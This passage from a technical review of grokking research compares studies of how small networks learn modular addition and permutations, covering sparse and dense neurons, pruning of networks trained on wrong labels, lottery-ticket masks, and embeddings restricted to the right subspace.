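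With an ordinary training method, the first hidden layer ended with an effective count of about 154. The count rose to 254 when the researchers changed only the gradients, rescaling them before each update so that every neuron in that layer received a gradient of the same size. The networks still grokked and used the rotation algorithm, with a test accuracy of 97.6%, compared with 99.8% with ordinary training. When the researchers made the same change in a network that had already grokked, the computation spread over almost the whole layer within 300 epochs, and test accuracy stayed above 98%.

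This happens because weight decay shrinks a neuron until it contributes almost nothing, unless the neuron's gradient is large relative to the decay term in its update. Rescaling each neuron's decay while leaving the gradients unchanged had the same effect as equalising the gradients.

These networks also show that a fall in the share of neurons in use during the delay need not mean that a sparser subnetwork has replaced a dense one. With ordinary training, that share, measured in the same way, was 99.7% when the network first fitted its data and between 59% and 67% when test accuracy reached 95%, and it hardly changed afterwards. Almost any network looks dense by this measure early in training, because random starting weights have similar norms in every neuron. Concentrating the computation in fewer neurons is also not necessary for generalisation on this task, since the equalised networks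 generalised with nearly every neuron in use. Sager and colleagues found that equalising the gradients spread the computation in parity networks too, although those generalised without a delay. The six-neuron solutions may therefore reflect the training method as well as the task.

Sparsity in frequencies is not universal either. Manir and Rupa found that a few frequencies dominated the embedding in two feedforward networks and a transformer after all three had grokked addition modulo 97. But Mehendale and Chopra also trained a network with a single hidden layer and no embedding, which spread its first-layer weights over about 45 of 48 frequencies and still reached 100% test accuracy. One reason is its loss, which penalised any difference between the scores and a target of exactly 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Such a target contains all frequencies equally, so leaving one out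 makes the scores less accurate. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan cite a related proof by Morwani and colleagues about one-hidden-layer networks. Under a particular measure of weight size, the networks that separate right from wrong answers most widely are made of neurons that each use a single frequency and together use every frequency.

Mehendale and Chopra also counted the independent directions in each weight matrix that the outputs depend on. In the transformers, the count fell from 27–53 per matrix 3,000 steps before the transition to 8–13 at the end. The final count is roughly what four frequencies would need, with a sine and a cosine for each. In the single-layer network, the count didn't fall.

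They also tested whether low dimension causes generalisation. They limited the transformer's embedding to 32, 24, 16 or 8 directions from the start. The final solution needs only about eight, but 15 of 20 runs failed to grok. Networks with a comparable embedding and no limit all succeeded. The extra directions may help the network find the solution, even though the network does not keep them.

### Permutations and other operations

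Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, asked whether networks solve other operations in a similar way. Their main example was reordering five objects, which can be done in 120 ways. The task is to predict which single reordering gives the same result as doing two in succession. Unlike in addition, the result depends on the order of the two inputs.

Rotation by an angle is a special case of a more general method. A representation of the group, in the mathematical sense rather than the sense of a network's internal activations, assigns a square matrix to every reordering so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. The network stores the matrices of its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer by how close the product is to that candidate's matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are two-by-two rotations, and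 each frequency corresponds to one representation.

The reorderings allow six useful assignments of this kind, and the main network used two. The simpler one gives each reordering a +1 or a −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of swaps produces it, which can only narrow 120 answers down to 60. The other gives each reordering a four-by-four matrix and can identify the exact answer. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 7 carried the first assignment, 119 carried the second and 2 were always off. The network is therefore sparse when measured by assignments but almost completely dense when measured by neurons.

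The network learned the simple assignment at around epoch 250 and the other at around epoch 50,000. The same three phases appeared, with some overlap, and test accuracy again jumped during cleanup. In a separate run, test accuracy jumped twice because the network learned different assignments at different times. Two jumps are hard to describe as a single switch from a dense subnetwork to a sparse one.

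Across 50 random starting points, networks most often settled on two assignments but sometimes used more. Which ones they settled on varied, and they didn't simply favour those with the smallest matrices. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the initial weights might already contain "lottery tickets", chance advantages that would let an observer predict the outcome before training.

### Frequencies that compete inside a neuron

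*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops that idea into a theory for networks with one hidden layer. A single neuron's random starting weights, read as a function of the input number, are a mixture of waves of every frequency, and by the end of training only one frequency remains.

For each frequency, let α be the strength of its wave in the neuron's incoming weights and β its strength in the outgoing weights. Let D be the misalignment between the two waves, an angle that is zero when their positions fit together. While all weights are small, the strengths grow approximately as

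dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt = pα² cos D,

and D shrinks towards zero. No other frequency appears in these equations, so the frequencies do not interfere with each other at this stage. They compete only in the sense of a race. A strong, well-aligned wave grows faster, and the growth itself speeds up further growth. If two well-aligned frequencies start in the same neuron and one is twice as strong, the weaker has not even doubled by the time the stronger has grown tenfold. The ticket here is a frequency in one neuron and not a set of weights that pruning could isolate. The proofs assume very small starting weights, training on the whole table and neurons that square their input, so they do not directly cover a network that has to generalise from part of the table.

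With p = 23 and 512 neurons, different frequencies came to dominate different neurons, and all 11 available frequencies were in use. The neurons also ended with similar strengths. Each neuron gives a noisy answer, and most of the noise cancels when the network adds the answers together, but some error remains. For 2 + 4 modulo 5, the theory predicts that the doubles of the two inputs, 4 and 3, also get extra score, but only half as much as the correct answer, 1. For a fixed number of neurons, the correct answer's score had the largest lead when the network used all frequencies. So this network is sparse within each neuron but dense in both neurons and frequencies, almost the opposite of the parity result.

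When He and colleagues trained on three quarters of the table with strong weight decay, the network grokked. In the memorising phase, all the frequencies in a neuron grew, but at different rates, giving a blurred version of the final solution. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies while the dominant one kept growing, and test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and test accuracy climbed slowly towards 100%. In this account, much of what disappears during the transition is unwanted frequencies in neurons that survive, not a separate memorising subnetwork. The overall weight norm was still rising during the first stage of generalisation, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' transformer it was falling.

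He and colleagues analyse the weights as waves from the outset, whereas Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from the training data. They measure how often each answer occurs with each input and show that, for small weights, these statistics determine the main part of the gradient. For modular addition, the statistics amount to shifts round a circle, and waves are the patterns that keep their shape under such shifts. The same method predicts different patterns for the bitwise operation XOR, and the networks they trained on XOR developed those patterns.

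Their theory also includes weight decay, which sets a threshold for each neuron. If one of the neuron's frequencies starts strong enough to outgrow the decay, the neuron grows and that frequency comes to dominate it. Otherwise the neuron shrinks. In a network with 2,000 hidden neurons, most shrank towards zero while a few grew, each with one dominant frequency, and test accuracy rose at the same time. Of the results on modular addition, this comes closest to the growth and decay that Merrill and colleagues saw in parity. It also agrees with Sager and colleagues' finding that the balance between gradient and decay determines which neurons remain. But the network was trained on 80% of the table, where the delay tends to be short, so the changes in the neurons and the rise in test accuracy may not coincide as closely when the delay is long.

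Wang and colleagues used simplified equations to predict, from the starting weights, which frequency would come to dominate each neuron. They tested the predictions with 50 neurons and the full addition table modulo 7. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the prediction was correct for 93% of those.

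## Removing neurons from networks trained on wrong labels

A network can produce a correct training label by memorising it or by applying the rule, but it can reliably produce a wrong label only by memorising it. Suppose the training set for addition modulo 5 contains 2 + 4 → 3. The rule gives 1, so a network that reliably answers 3 must have memorised that pair. Accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs, scored against the wrong labels, therefore measures memorisation directly.

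Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, used wrong labels to look for separate memorising and generalising neurons. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on addition modulo 97. They used half of the 9,409 pairs for training and gave 35% of those a random label, leaving roughly 3,060 correct examples and 1,650 wrong ones. The neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU, so that the weights that solve the task can be written down exactly. After 2,000 updates without weight decay, the network reproduced nearly all its training labels, including the wrong ones, and answered nearly all held-out pairs correctly. Doshi and colleagues call this state coexistence.

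### Scoring each neuron

To find out whether the same neurons did both jobs, they needed a score for each neuron. They took one from Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, who had borrowed it from physics. It measures how closely a neuron's weights follow a single wave, as they do in networks that add by rotation. If sₖ is the share of the total energy (the squared strength of the waves) at frequency k, the inverse participation ratio is

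IPR = Σ sₖ².

If the energy is spread equally over m frequencies, each share is 1/m and the ratio is m × (1/m)² = 1/m. The ratio is therefore 1 for one frequency, 0.25 for four and about 0.02 for 48. Unequal shares give values in between. For example, 90% at one frequency and 10% at another gives 0.82. Doshi and colleagues averaged the ratio over a neuron's weights for the first input, the second input and the output.

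The ratio depends on the shape of a neuron's weights, not their size, so pruning by it differs from the norm-based pruning used on parity. It is measured for each neuron separately, so every neuron can have a high ratio even in a network that uses all the frequencies, as long as each neuron uses only one. Gromov found that the average ratio rose slowly from the start of training, rose faster around the time of generalisation, and kept rising after test accuracy had reached 100%.

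### Pruning in two orders

In the coexistence network, the ratios formed a low cluster and a high cluster. Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, starting from either the lowest or the highest ratio.

Removing the neurons with the lowest ratios first steadily reduced accuracy on the wrong labels, while accuracy on held-out pairs and correctly labelled training pairs stayed high. Overall training accuracy levelled off near 65%, the share of labels that were correct. Removing the neurons with the highest ratios first reduced accuracy on held-out pairs and correctly labelled training pairs, but the network still reproduced the wrong labels.

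They repeated the experiment on a network trained with moderate weight decay, which reproduced only some of the wrong labels. Removing its high-ratio neurons made it reproduce more of them. This is direct evidence of competition for the output, because the network still stored the memorised labels and the generalising neurons had been outweighing them. The output scores fit this explanation. For a wrongly labelled pair, they peaked at both the wrong label and the true sum. The wrong label's peak was higher without weight decay, the two were similar with moderate decay, and the true sum's peak was much higher with strong decay.

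The neurons' roles are not fully separate, however. The wave solution produces small errors in the scores, and without weight decay the low-ratio neurons help cancel them. Removing these neurons therefore sometimes increases the test loss, though it leaves test accuracy unchanged.

### Conversion, suppression and unlearning

Stronger weight decay changed both the network's behaviour and its mix of neurons. The weight decay values below look large because the optimiser multiplies them by its step size of 0.01.

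| Weight decay | Wrong labels reproduced | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Neurons at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly all | near 100% | a low-ratio and a high-ratio cluster |
| 5 | some | near 100% | more with high ratios |
| 15 | none | near 100% | almost all with high ratios |
| 20 | none | rises, then falls to chance | weights shrink towards zero |

Dropout had a similar effect. Doshi and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A network of 500 neurons has about ten for each of the 48 frequencies, so the wave solution still works when dropout removes a few at random, whereas a memorised answer is more fragile. They conclude that weight decay and dropout convert memorising neurons into generalising ones. However, they compared separately trained networks, which shows that the proportions differ, and did not follow individual neurons as they changed.

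Batch normalisation, by contrast, rescales each neuron's output across a batch of examples and then multiplies it by a learned factor. In networks trained this way, the low-ratio neurons remained even when the network reproduced none of the wrong labels. Their learned factors were small and those of the high-ratio neurons were large, so training had reduced the memorising neurons' influence without removing them. However, a deeper ReLU network still reproduced the wrong labels under batch normalisation.

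With enough weight decay, training has two stages. The network first groks in the usual way and reaches high accuracy on both the training labels and the held-out pairs. Later it unlearns the wrong labels, and training accuracy drops suddenly from 100% to about 65%.

This order of events is a problem for the idea that a network generalises by abandoning what it has memorised. The pruning experiments did find the two separable sets of neurons that the competition account needs. But the network answered held-out pairs correctly while its memorised answers were still intact, and without weight decay it never lost them. Ordinary grokking may differ, because the rule can't reproduce wrong labels and the network has to keep memorising them to fit them. With clean data, the rule fits every training pair, so weight decay can remove the memorised answers without increasing the training loss.

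The result also doesn't match the "sparse" half of the dense-to-sparse account. Under strong weight decay, almost every neuron in the network ended up with wave-shaped weights. The test loss rose steadily as Doshi and colleagues removed these neurons, so they were contributing to its predictions. Accuracy is less sensitive than loss, and many neurons can be removed before it falls. In networks of 500 to 10,000 neurons, the number of neurons needed to keep the rule grew with width, but more slowly than width.

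Wang and colleagues got a different result for the number of neurons. They trained the network described earlier, in which most of the 2,000 neurons shrank towards zero, with 10% wrong labels. Without weight decay, it memorised everything and failed on held-out pairs. A small amount of decay led to coexistence, and five times as much made the network drop the wrong labels. Correctly labelled pairs drove almost all of the growth of the few surviving neurons. The experiments differ in width, loss and how the optimiser applies weight decay, and Sager and colleagues' results suggest that such details can change how many neurons survive.

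### The rule under 80% wrong labels

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (May 2026), Liu and Lu tested whether the two sets of neurons remain separable when most labels are wrong. They trained ReLU networks with 17 to 4,097 hidden neurons on addition modulo 113, using half of the addition table for training, 20% for choosing neurons and 30% for testing. They mislabelled up to 80% of the training pairs and trained for 200,000 epochs with weight decay. At 80%, only about 1,280 training labels are correct, equal to a tenth of the whole table.

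At this noise level the networks did badly on the test pairs. Liu and Lu then filtered each neuron. They found the strongest frequency in its outgoing weights, kept that frequency in both its incoming and outgoing weights, and deleted everything else. Sufficiently wide networks then reached nearly perfect test accuracy. A network built from the deleted parts still reproduced many of the wrong labels but had learned little of the rule. The trained networks therefore contained the rule, but memorisation kept it from showing in their test accuracy, much as memorising components masked the early rotation circuit in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

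Although filtering uses knowledge of the solution, it can't put the rule into the network by itself, because waves of the right shape add numbers correctly only if their positions fit together. In the filtered neurons, the positions of the two input waves added up to roughly the position of the output wave, as the exact solution requires.

Selecting whole neurons worked much less well than filtering. Liu and Lu ranked neurons by the inverse participation ratio and kept the top group that did best on pairs set aside for making this choice. They also tried ranking by "neuron strength", which estimates the largest contribution a neuron can make to the output and requires no assumptions about waves. Both scores improved test accuracy by similar amounts, mostly when few labels were wrong. Filtering only the selected neurons also fell well short of filtering the whole network, so the discarded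 neurons must have held part of the rule.

These results confirm that memorisation and generalisation coexist, and partly confirm that they use separate neurons. In wide networks, the group of neurons that was best for the rule did not overlap with the smallest group that could reproduce the wrong labels. But under heavy noise, many neurons do both, carrying the rule in their strongest frequency and memorised labels in their other frequencies. Doshi and colleagues' experiment could not have revealed this, because their network already answered nearly all held-out pairs correctly before pruning. It showed that the high-ratio neurons were sufficient for the rule, but not whether the other neurons also held some of it.

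The memorised labels and the general rule also respond differently when the neurons' activation function is changed. He and colleagues had found that a ReLU network trained on clean data kept perfect accuracy when they replaced ReLU with squaring after training. Liu and Lu made the same replacement in their noisy networks. Test accuracy held steady or improved, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell. Only the memorised labels therefore depend on the exact shape of the ReLU function.

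In a transformer trained with wrong labels, Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer. Test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, and accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 100% to 36.8%. Generalisation and memorisation separated less cleanly here than in the networks with one hidden layer, and the result comes from a single small test.

### Why wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu also noticed that, at the very start of training, the networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the number of examples that share both a label and an input. Early in training, learning one example helps the network with others that have the same label, and it helps most if they also share an input. In a correct addition table, each answer occurs only once in every row and column, so no two examples share both. A random label often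 matches another label in its row or column. If 10% of the labels in a full table are wrong, a wrongly labelled example shares its label and an input with about two others on average, compared with about 0.2 for a correctly labelled example.

This lets memorisation begin slightly earlier, but it can't explain the delay in grokking, because the network fits both kinds of label long before test accuracy rises. It is also unclear whether the result holds beyond arithmetic. Liu and Lu report the same order on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 5% of labels wrong, accuracy after one epoch was 10.9% on wrong labels and 2.9% on correct ones. Guessing among ten digits would give 10%, so the 10.9% may not reflect any memorisation.

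### Memories that use the rule's own neurons

Experiments on other tasks also find that a network's inner layers can hold correct information when its output is wrong. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on partly shuffled labels. They used the same shuffled labels to build a simple classifier on the activations of each inner layer. In all but one of their settings, the classifier for at least one layer was markedly more accurate on true labels than the network's own output.

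Results from image networks don't support the idea that memorisation is dense, at least for single examples. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) trained such networks on data with 10% wrong labels and counted how many neurons, or channels in convolutional networks, had to be removed to change one prediction. The number was often around five for a memorised wrong label and considerably higher for a correctly labelled example. The memorising subnetwork could still be dense, because thousands of memorised examples that each depend on a different set of five neurons could together occupy most of a layer.

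Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found that the same neurons held both the rule and the memorised wrong answers. They trained a four-layer transformer to add four-digit numbers, with 5% of the training answers wrong. By step 4,000 the network gave the correct first digit for almost all the wrongly labelled sums, and it started to memorise the wrong answers only after step 5,000. Even then, the third layer favoured the correct digit in about half of these sums, before the last layer replaced it.

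After memorising the wrong answers, the network's neurons responded to most sums as before, with small exceptions for the memorised ones. The network had not built a separate store for those answers. One neuron's activation for 3536 + 4028, for example, fell from 2.07 to 0.18. When Du and colleagues restored the earlier activations in the upper layers, the network lost much of its memory of the wrong answers but could still add. But this network had learned the rule first, whereas in grokking a network memorises before it learns a rule, so its early memories can't have formed in this way.

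## Giving a network the final structure in advance

Removing neurons from a trained network can show where it stores the rule, but not why the rule took so long to learn. To study the delay, researchers can give an untrained network part of the finished solution and see whether the delay remains. Leon's parity experiment came close to this, but it could not separate the benefit of having fewer connections from the benefit of having the right ones. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2023, revised 2025) compared these two benefits on modular addition.

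### The lottery ticket procedure

Their method comes from research on making networks smaller. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin introduced it, and Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, break it down into steps:

1. Give the network random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Prune the weights that ended up smallest, and record the choice in a mask.
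4. Reset the remaining weights to their starting values.
5. Retrain the network while holding the pruned weights at zero.

Suppose five weights start at 0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.8 and −0.1, and training changes them to 1.2, 0.05, 0.9, −0.1 and 0.02. Pruning 60% of them keeps the first and third, so the mask is 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 and retraining starts from 0.5, 0, 0.2, 0, 0. The fourth weight had the largest starting value, but the mask removes it because training made it small. Only the mask carries over from the first training run to the second.

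Frankle and Carbin found that image classifiers could lose 95% or more of their weights in this way without becoming less accurate. The same mask worked poorly with new random starting weights. They concluded that a large network contains a few small subnetworks whose starting weights happen to suit the task, and called these winning lottery tickets.

### Grokked tickets

Minegishi and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 67, using 40% of the 4,489 pairs. The network assigns each number a vector of 500 entries, adds the two vectors and passes the sum through 48 hidden neurons. After it had generalised, they pruned 60% of its weights, reset the rest and retrained it. They call the result a grokked ticket.

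Like Zhao, they measured the delay as the ratio of generalisation time to memorisation time, which is 1 if there is no delay. The grokked ticket reached high test accuracy at about the epoch when the dense network reached high training accuracy, so the ratio did not fall merely because memorisation became slower. The mask removed nearly all of the delay. Grokked tickets also generalised sooner than dense networks on subtraction, multiplication and handwritten digits, and in a small transformer.

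The mask had to come from a network that was at least close to generalising. Masks from before about epoch 25,000 did not lead to full generalisation, although the network had already memorised its training data by epoch 2,000. The pruning rate mattered less, since rates of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% all made the network generalise sooner, with 50% the fastest. At 90% the network failed to generalise, perhaps because too few weights were left. The solution is therefore far less sparse than in the parity task, where six of 1,000 neurons were enough, although a network with 48 hidden neurons has far fewer it can do without.

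The benefit also did not come from removing whole neurons. The mask had cut every incoming connection of some neurons, which accounted for 18.75% of the connections, equivalent to nine of the 48 neurons. When Minegishi and colleagues removed only those neurons, the network generalised no sooner. When they restored those neurons and kept the rest of the mask, it generalised almost as quickly as the full ticket. The useful part of the mask was therefore in the connections of the remaining neurons, which fits poorly with the dense-to-sparse account because that account is based on the number of active neurons.

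### Controls for norm and sparsity

Pruning also reduces the weight norm, and according to some theories, a falling norm is what ends the delay. To test this, Minegishi and colleagues shrank all the starting weights of a dense network by the same factor until their norm matched the ticket's. They did this once for the usual L2 norm and once for the L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values. The two norms require different factors. If a mask keeps a random 40% of the weights, the L1 norm falls to 40% of its original value but the L2 norm only to about 63%, the square root of 0.4.

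Both dense networks generalised slightly sooner than the original network but much later than the grokked ticket. So a smaller starting norm can't explain most of the ticket's advantage. The control sets only the starting norm, so the norm may still matter later in training.

For sparsity, they compared the ticket with networks that had lost the same share of their weights by other methods. One was random pruning. The other three choose weights before training:

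- SNIP removes the weights that seem to have the least effect on the loss.
- GraSP tries to preserve the flow of gradients through the network.
- SynFlow uses only the sizes of the weights and avoids cutting off a whole layer.

None of the four made the network generalise sooner than the dense one. Some pruned networks took longer.

These comparisons rule out sparsity alone as the explanation, but they are less varied than they look. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, shuffled the masks from SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow within each layer of several image classifiers. The shuffled masks worked as well as the originals or better, so in those networks the methods were useful for choosing how many weights to remove from each layer, but not which ones. If the same is true for modular addition, all four controls amount to random pruning with different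 proportions per layer. Masks from fully trained networks do lose accuracy when shuffled, so shuffling the grokked mask within each layer would be a stricter control.

The early masks make a better comparison. They come from the same network as the grokked mask, remove the same share of its weights and use the same criterion. The only difference is that Minegishi and colleagues took them before the network had generalised. Their failure suggests that the connections that become large during memorisation are not the ones the network needs to compute the rule.

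### What a mask carries over

Minegishi and colleagues conclude from these controls that the delay is the time needed to find a good structure, and that neither a smaller norm nor sparsity can replace that structure. The controls weaken the explanations based on norm and sparsity, but they do not establish the one based on structure, particularly because "good structure" is so broad. A mask from a solved network could help, for example, by removing connections used for memorising, giving the network better features from the start, or making changes to the weights that training would otherwise have had to make.

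There is good evidence for the last of these. Zhou and colleagues applied masks from trained networks to the untrained starting weights, without retraining. On handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10%, the networks reached almost 40% accuracy. Masks that also removed every weight whose sign had changed during training raised this to 80%. This works because pruning sets to zero the weights that training was already moving towards zero, so masking has part of the same effect as training.

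Another result from Minegishi and colleagues fits this explanation. With 81% of its weights pruned, the grokked ticket reached full test accuracy when retrained without weight decay. They infer that weight decay helps a network find the right structure but is not needed afterwards. However, the mask had removed the weights that were small in the first run, which used weight decay, so the ticket already had the effect of weight decay before retraining began.

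A mask also carries a lot of information. The embedding and first layer of the modular-addition network contain 57,500 weights. Specifying an arbitrary 40% of them takes about 56,000 bits, more than three times as many as listing all the held-out answers. The first network never saw those answers, so the mask does not leak test data, but it does contain the outcome of tens of thousands of epochs of training. The grokked masks show periodic patterns like those in the trained weights, while the masks from the other pruning methods do not.

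*Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen et al., 2022) describes geometrically what a mask contributes. If each weight is one coordinate, a network with three weights is a point in three-dimensional space, and removing one weight confines it to a plane. A mask therefore selects a flat region that runs along some of the coordinate axes, called an axial subspace. In image classifiers, successful masks selected subspaces that pass through a region of accurate solutions connected to the solution training had already found. The mask thus restricts the second run to a part of weight space where a good solution is known to exist.

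In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) examined the features directly. They trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas, a task where they knew which patterns the neurons should develop. Then they compared a random mask with a mask from a trained network, each keeping half the weights in a 32-neuron layer. At the start of retraining, about 37% of all possible places held near-correct patterns under either mask. But of the places where the dense network ended up with a correct pattern, 67% were already nearly correct under the trained mask, compared with 46% under the random one.

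The retrained networks often rebuilt a pattern in a different neuron, so the mask did not preserve a fixed circuit. Bebchuk and Shavit argue that the mask preserves a favourable starting point for a set of features. They did not study delayed generalisation, and the difference in final accuracy was small (76.7% against 73.6%). Still, the same process could explain grokked tickets. Minegishi and colleagues found that many of the ticket's neurons had periodic weights by epoch 2,000, whereas the dense network developed such weights only around the time it generalised.

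### Following the mask and pruning without training

If finding the right structure ends the delay, the mask should change as the network generalises. Minegishi and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard distance, which for two masks is

1 − (number of weights both keep) / (number of weights at least one keeps).

For the masks 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0, one weight is in both and three are in at least one, so the distance is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The distance is 0 for identical masks and averages about 0.75 for two random masks that each keep 40% of the weights.

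They compared successive masks during training and found that the structure changed rapidly as test accuracy rose. The masks in every layer also came to resemble those of the grokked ticket. Structure and test accuracy also changed together in polynomial regression and sparse parity. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because the masks are based on the sizes of the weights, so any theory in which many weights grow or shrink during the transition predicts that the masks will change. Masks near the end of training must also become similar to the final one.

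The edge-popup test is a more direct intervention. Edge-popup is an algorithm that improves a network by choosing connections while leaving the weights fixed. Every connection from a neuron i to a neuron j has a score s, and the network uses only the connections with the highest scores. Training updates the scores by

s ← s − α × (∂L/∂I) × Z × w,

where Z is the output of neuron i, w is the weight of the connection, I is the total input to neuron j, L is the loss and α is the step size. If the signal through a connection would reduce the loss, its score rises.

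When Minegishi and colleagues applied this to a network that had memorised its training data, choosing connections alone raised its test accuracy to 92%. In the 2023 experiments, the algorithm also worked at every network width they tried when it started from memorised weights, but it failed in the narrower networks when it started from random weights. The weights of a memorising network must therefore already contain much of what is needed to generalise. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a rotation circuit forms before test accuracy rises.

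This does not show that generalisation was delayed only because the network still had the wrong connections. Edge-popup is itself a training method that adjusts the scores, and it also lowers the norm of the weights in use by setting many of them to zero. In the same comparison, ordinary training with weight decay reached 100%. Changing the structure alone can produce most of the improvement, but adjusting the weights does at least as well.

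The comparison also included four measures that treat the network as a graph, such as the average number of links on the path between two neurons. These barely changed in the comparison, but over a full training run, paths got longer and local clusters got looser as test accuracy rose. If structure matters most, general measures of connectivity do not capture the relevant part very well. The periodic patterns in the masks are a better candidate, but they are features of the solution and would fit a representation-learning account equally well.

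### Giving the network features instead of connections

*Let Me Grok for You* (2025) supplies features through an embedding instead of a mask. A smaller, weaker network trains until it partly generalises, and a larger network then starts with a copy of its embedding. The larger network generalises without the usual delay. The embedding can therefore come from a network that has only partly solved the task, whereas a grokked mask has to come from one that has nearly or fully solved it.

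*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) varied which structure the network was given. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 97 with an extra loss that pulled together the representations of training pairs in the same group and pushed apart those in different groups. The pairs were grouped by their sum a + b, by their difference a − b, or at random. Grouping by difference fits subtraction, which is the wrong task but needs the same waves as addition.

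| Extra loss | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 |
| Grouped by a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Grouped by a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Grouped at random | 0 of 20 |

Howe concludes that the delay is the time it takes to form the right representation. The contrast between the coherent and random groupings shows that the content of the extra loss matters. But networks without the extra loss always generalised, so the correct grouping made success less likely. Even at its strongest setting, the correct grouping sped up the median run by only about 20%, and two of ten runs failed. One run generalised at epoch 2,000, compared with 5,500 for the same starting weights without the extra loss. The random grouping probably hindered generalisation, because the only way to satisfy it is to memorise the groups.

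Howe's control for norm goes further than that of Minegishi and colleagues because it covers all of training. The extra loss doubled or tripled the weight norm. When Howe forced 15 ordinary networks to follow the same norm at every epoch, none generalised, so the networks with the correct grouping had succeeded despite their higher norm. When Howe kept the correct grouping but held the norm low, all ten networks generalised, with a median speed-up of 8.6 times over ordinary training. Good features worked much better at a low norm, so a complete explanation of the delay has to include both features and norm.

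### Starting in the right subspace

Jeong and colleagues carried out the strongest test of this kind. In their main task, the network had to combine two reorderings from S5, the set of all 120 reorderings of five objects. They calculated the structure they supplied from the task, rather than taking it from a trained network as with a grokked mask.

The calculation uses the assignments of matrices to reorderings that Chughtai and colleagues found inside trained networks. Any one coordinate of the embedding gives each of the 120 reorderings a number, so it is a list of 120 numbers. Each of the 16 positions in the four-by-four matrices also gives a list of 120 numbers. All the lists that one can make by scaling and adding these 16 form a 16-dimensional subspace of the 120-dimensional space, which Jeong and colleagues call the right subspace. To remove everything outside it from an embedding,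 they multiply the embedding by the matrix

P = (d/120) × Σ χ(g)R(g),

where the sum runs over all reorderings g. Here d is 4, the size of the matrices, χ(g) is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix for g, and R(g) rearranges a list of 120 numbers according to g. For modular addition, the same method gives the cosine and sine of a single frequency.

A suitable subspace must meet two conditions. Its matrices must distinguish the reordering that changes nothing from all the others, which the simpler assignment of +1 and −1 does not do. It must also include all the entries of the matrices, because the exact solution multiplies whole matrices. Jeong and colleagues prove that symmetry leaves only a short list of candidate subspaces. On S5, only two subspaces of the smallest size meet both conditions.

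They then trained networks from several starting conditions.

| Embedding | Result |
|---|---|
| No restriction | generalises at step 64,050 (median) |
| Kept in the right subspace throughout | generalises at step 150 (median) |
| Moved into the right subspace once, at the start | generalises at steps 240 to 270 |
| Kept in half of the right subspace | never generalises |
| Kept in a random subspace of the same size | never fits the training data |

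The delay disappeared in all twenty runs with the restriction, and the networks still generalised without weight decay. The result also held on twelve groups with up to 720 elements and in transformers with up to twelve layers. Low dimension alone did not help, which agrees with Mehendale and Chopra's finding that limiting the number of directions in an embedding usually prevented grokking.

A partial head start shortened the delay in a regular way. Let α be the share of the starting embedding's squared norm that lies in the right subspace. For random weights this is about 16/120, or 0.13. Jeong and colleagues rotated the starting embedding to raise α without changing any norms, and found that the time to generalise followed

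τ = t₀ + C × α^(−p),

where t₀, C and p are constants fitted to the data. Using only the rotated runs, the formula predicted 63,158 steps for networks with random starting weights, within 1.4% of the observed median. Rotating towards a random subspace had no effect. The formula describes the timing well, but Jeong and colleagues do not have an established mechanism for it, and p changed from 3.2 to 4.4 with a different set of starting weights.

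Their networks also moved towards the subspace on their own. The median share was 0.545 at generalisation and 0.905 by the end of training. To test whether this movement affects the delay, the researchers paused ordinary runs at step 5,000 and rotated the embedding towards the right subspace. The networks then generalised 2.2 times sooner. The same rotation at step 30,000 made them generalise only 1.4 times sooner, as expected if they had already moved part of the way.

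### A mask and a subspace compared

Both methods restrict a network to part of the space it could otherwise use, but they suggest different explanations for the delay. Training has to find which connections to keep if the important structure is a mask, whereas if it is a subspace, training has to align the embedding with that subspace, which doesn't require removing any connections. For example, the cosine list at frequency 1 for addition modulo 5 is 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31. None of these entries is zero, so an embedding can lie entirely in the right subspace and still use every weight.

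The subspace also depends less on the particular run than a lottery ticket mask does. It worked for all twenty sets of starting weights, while a mask normally works only with the weights it came from. One plausible connection is that a grokked mask removes the starting weights that point away from the useful features, which leaves the remaining weights closer to those features. Bebchuk and Shavit observed something like this on logical formulas. One could test the idea on S5 by measuring how much a grokked mask raises α before retraining.

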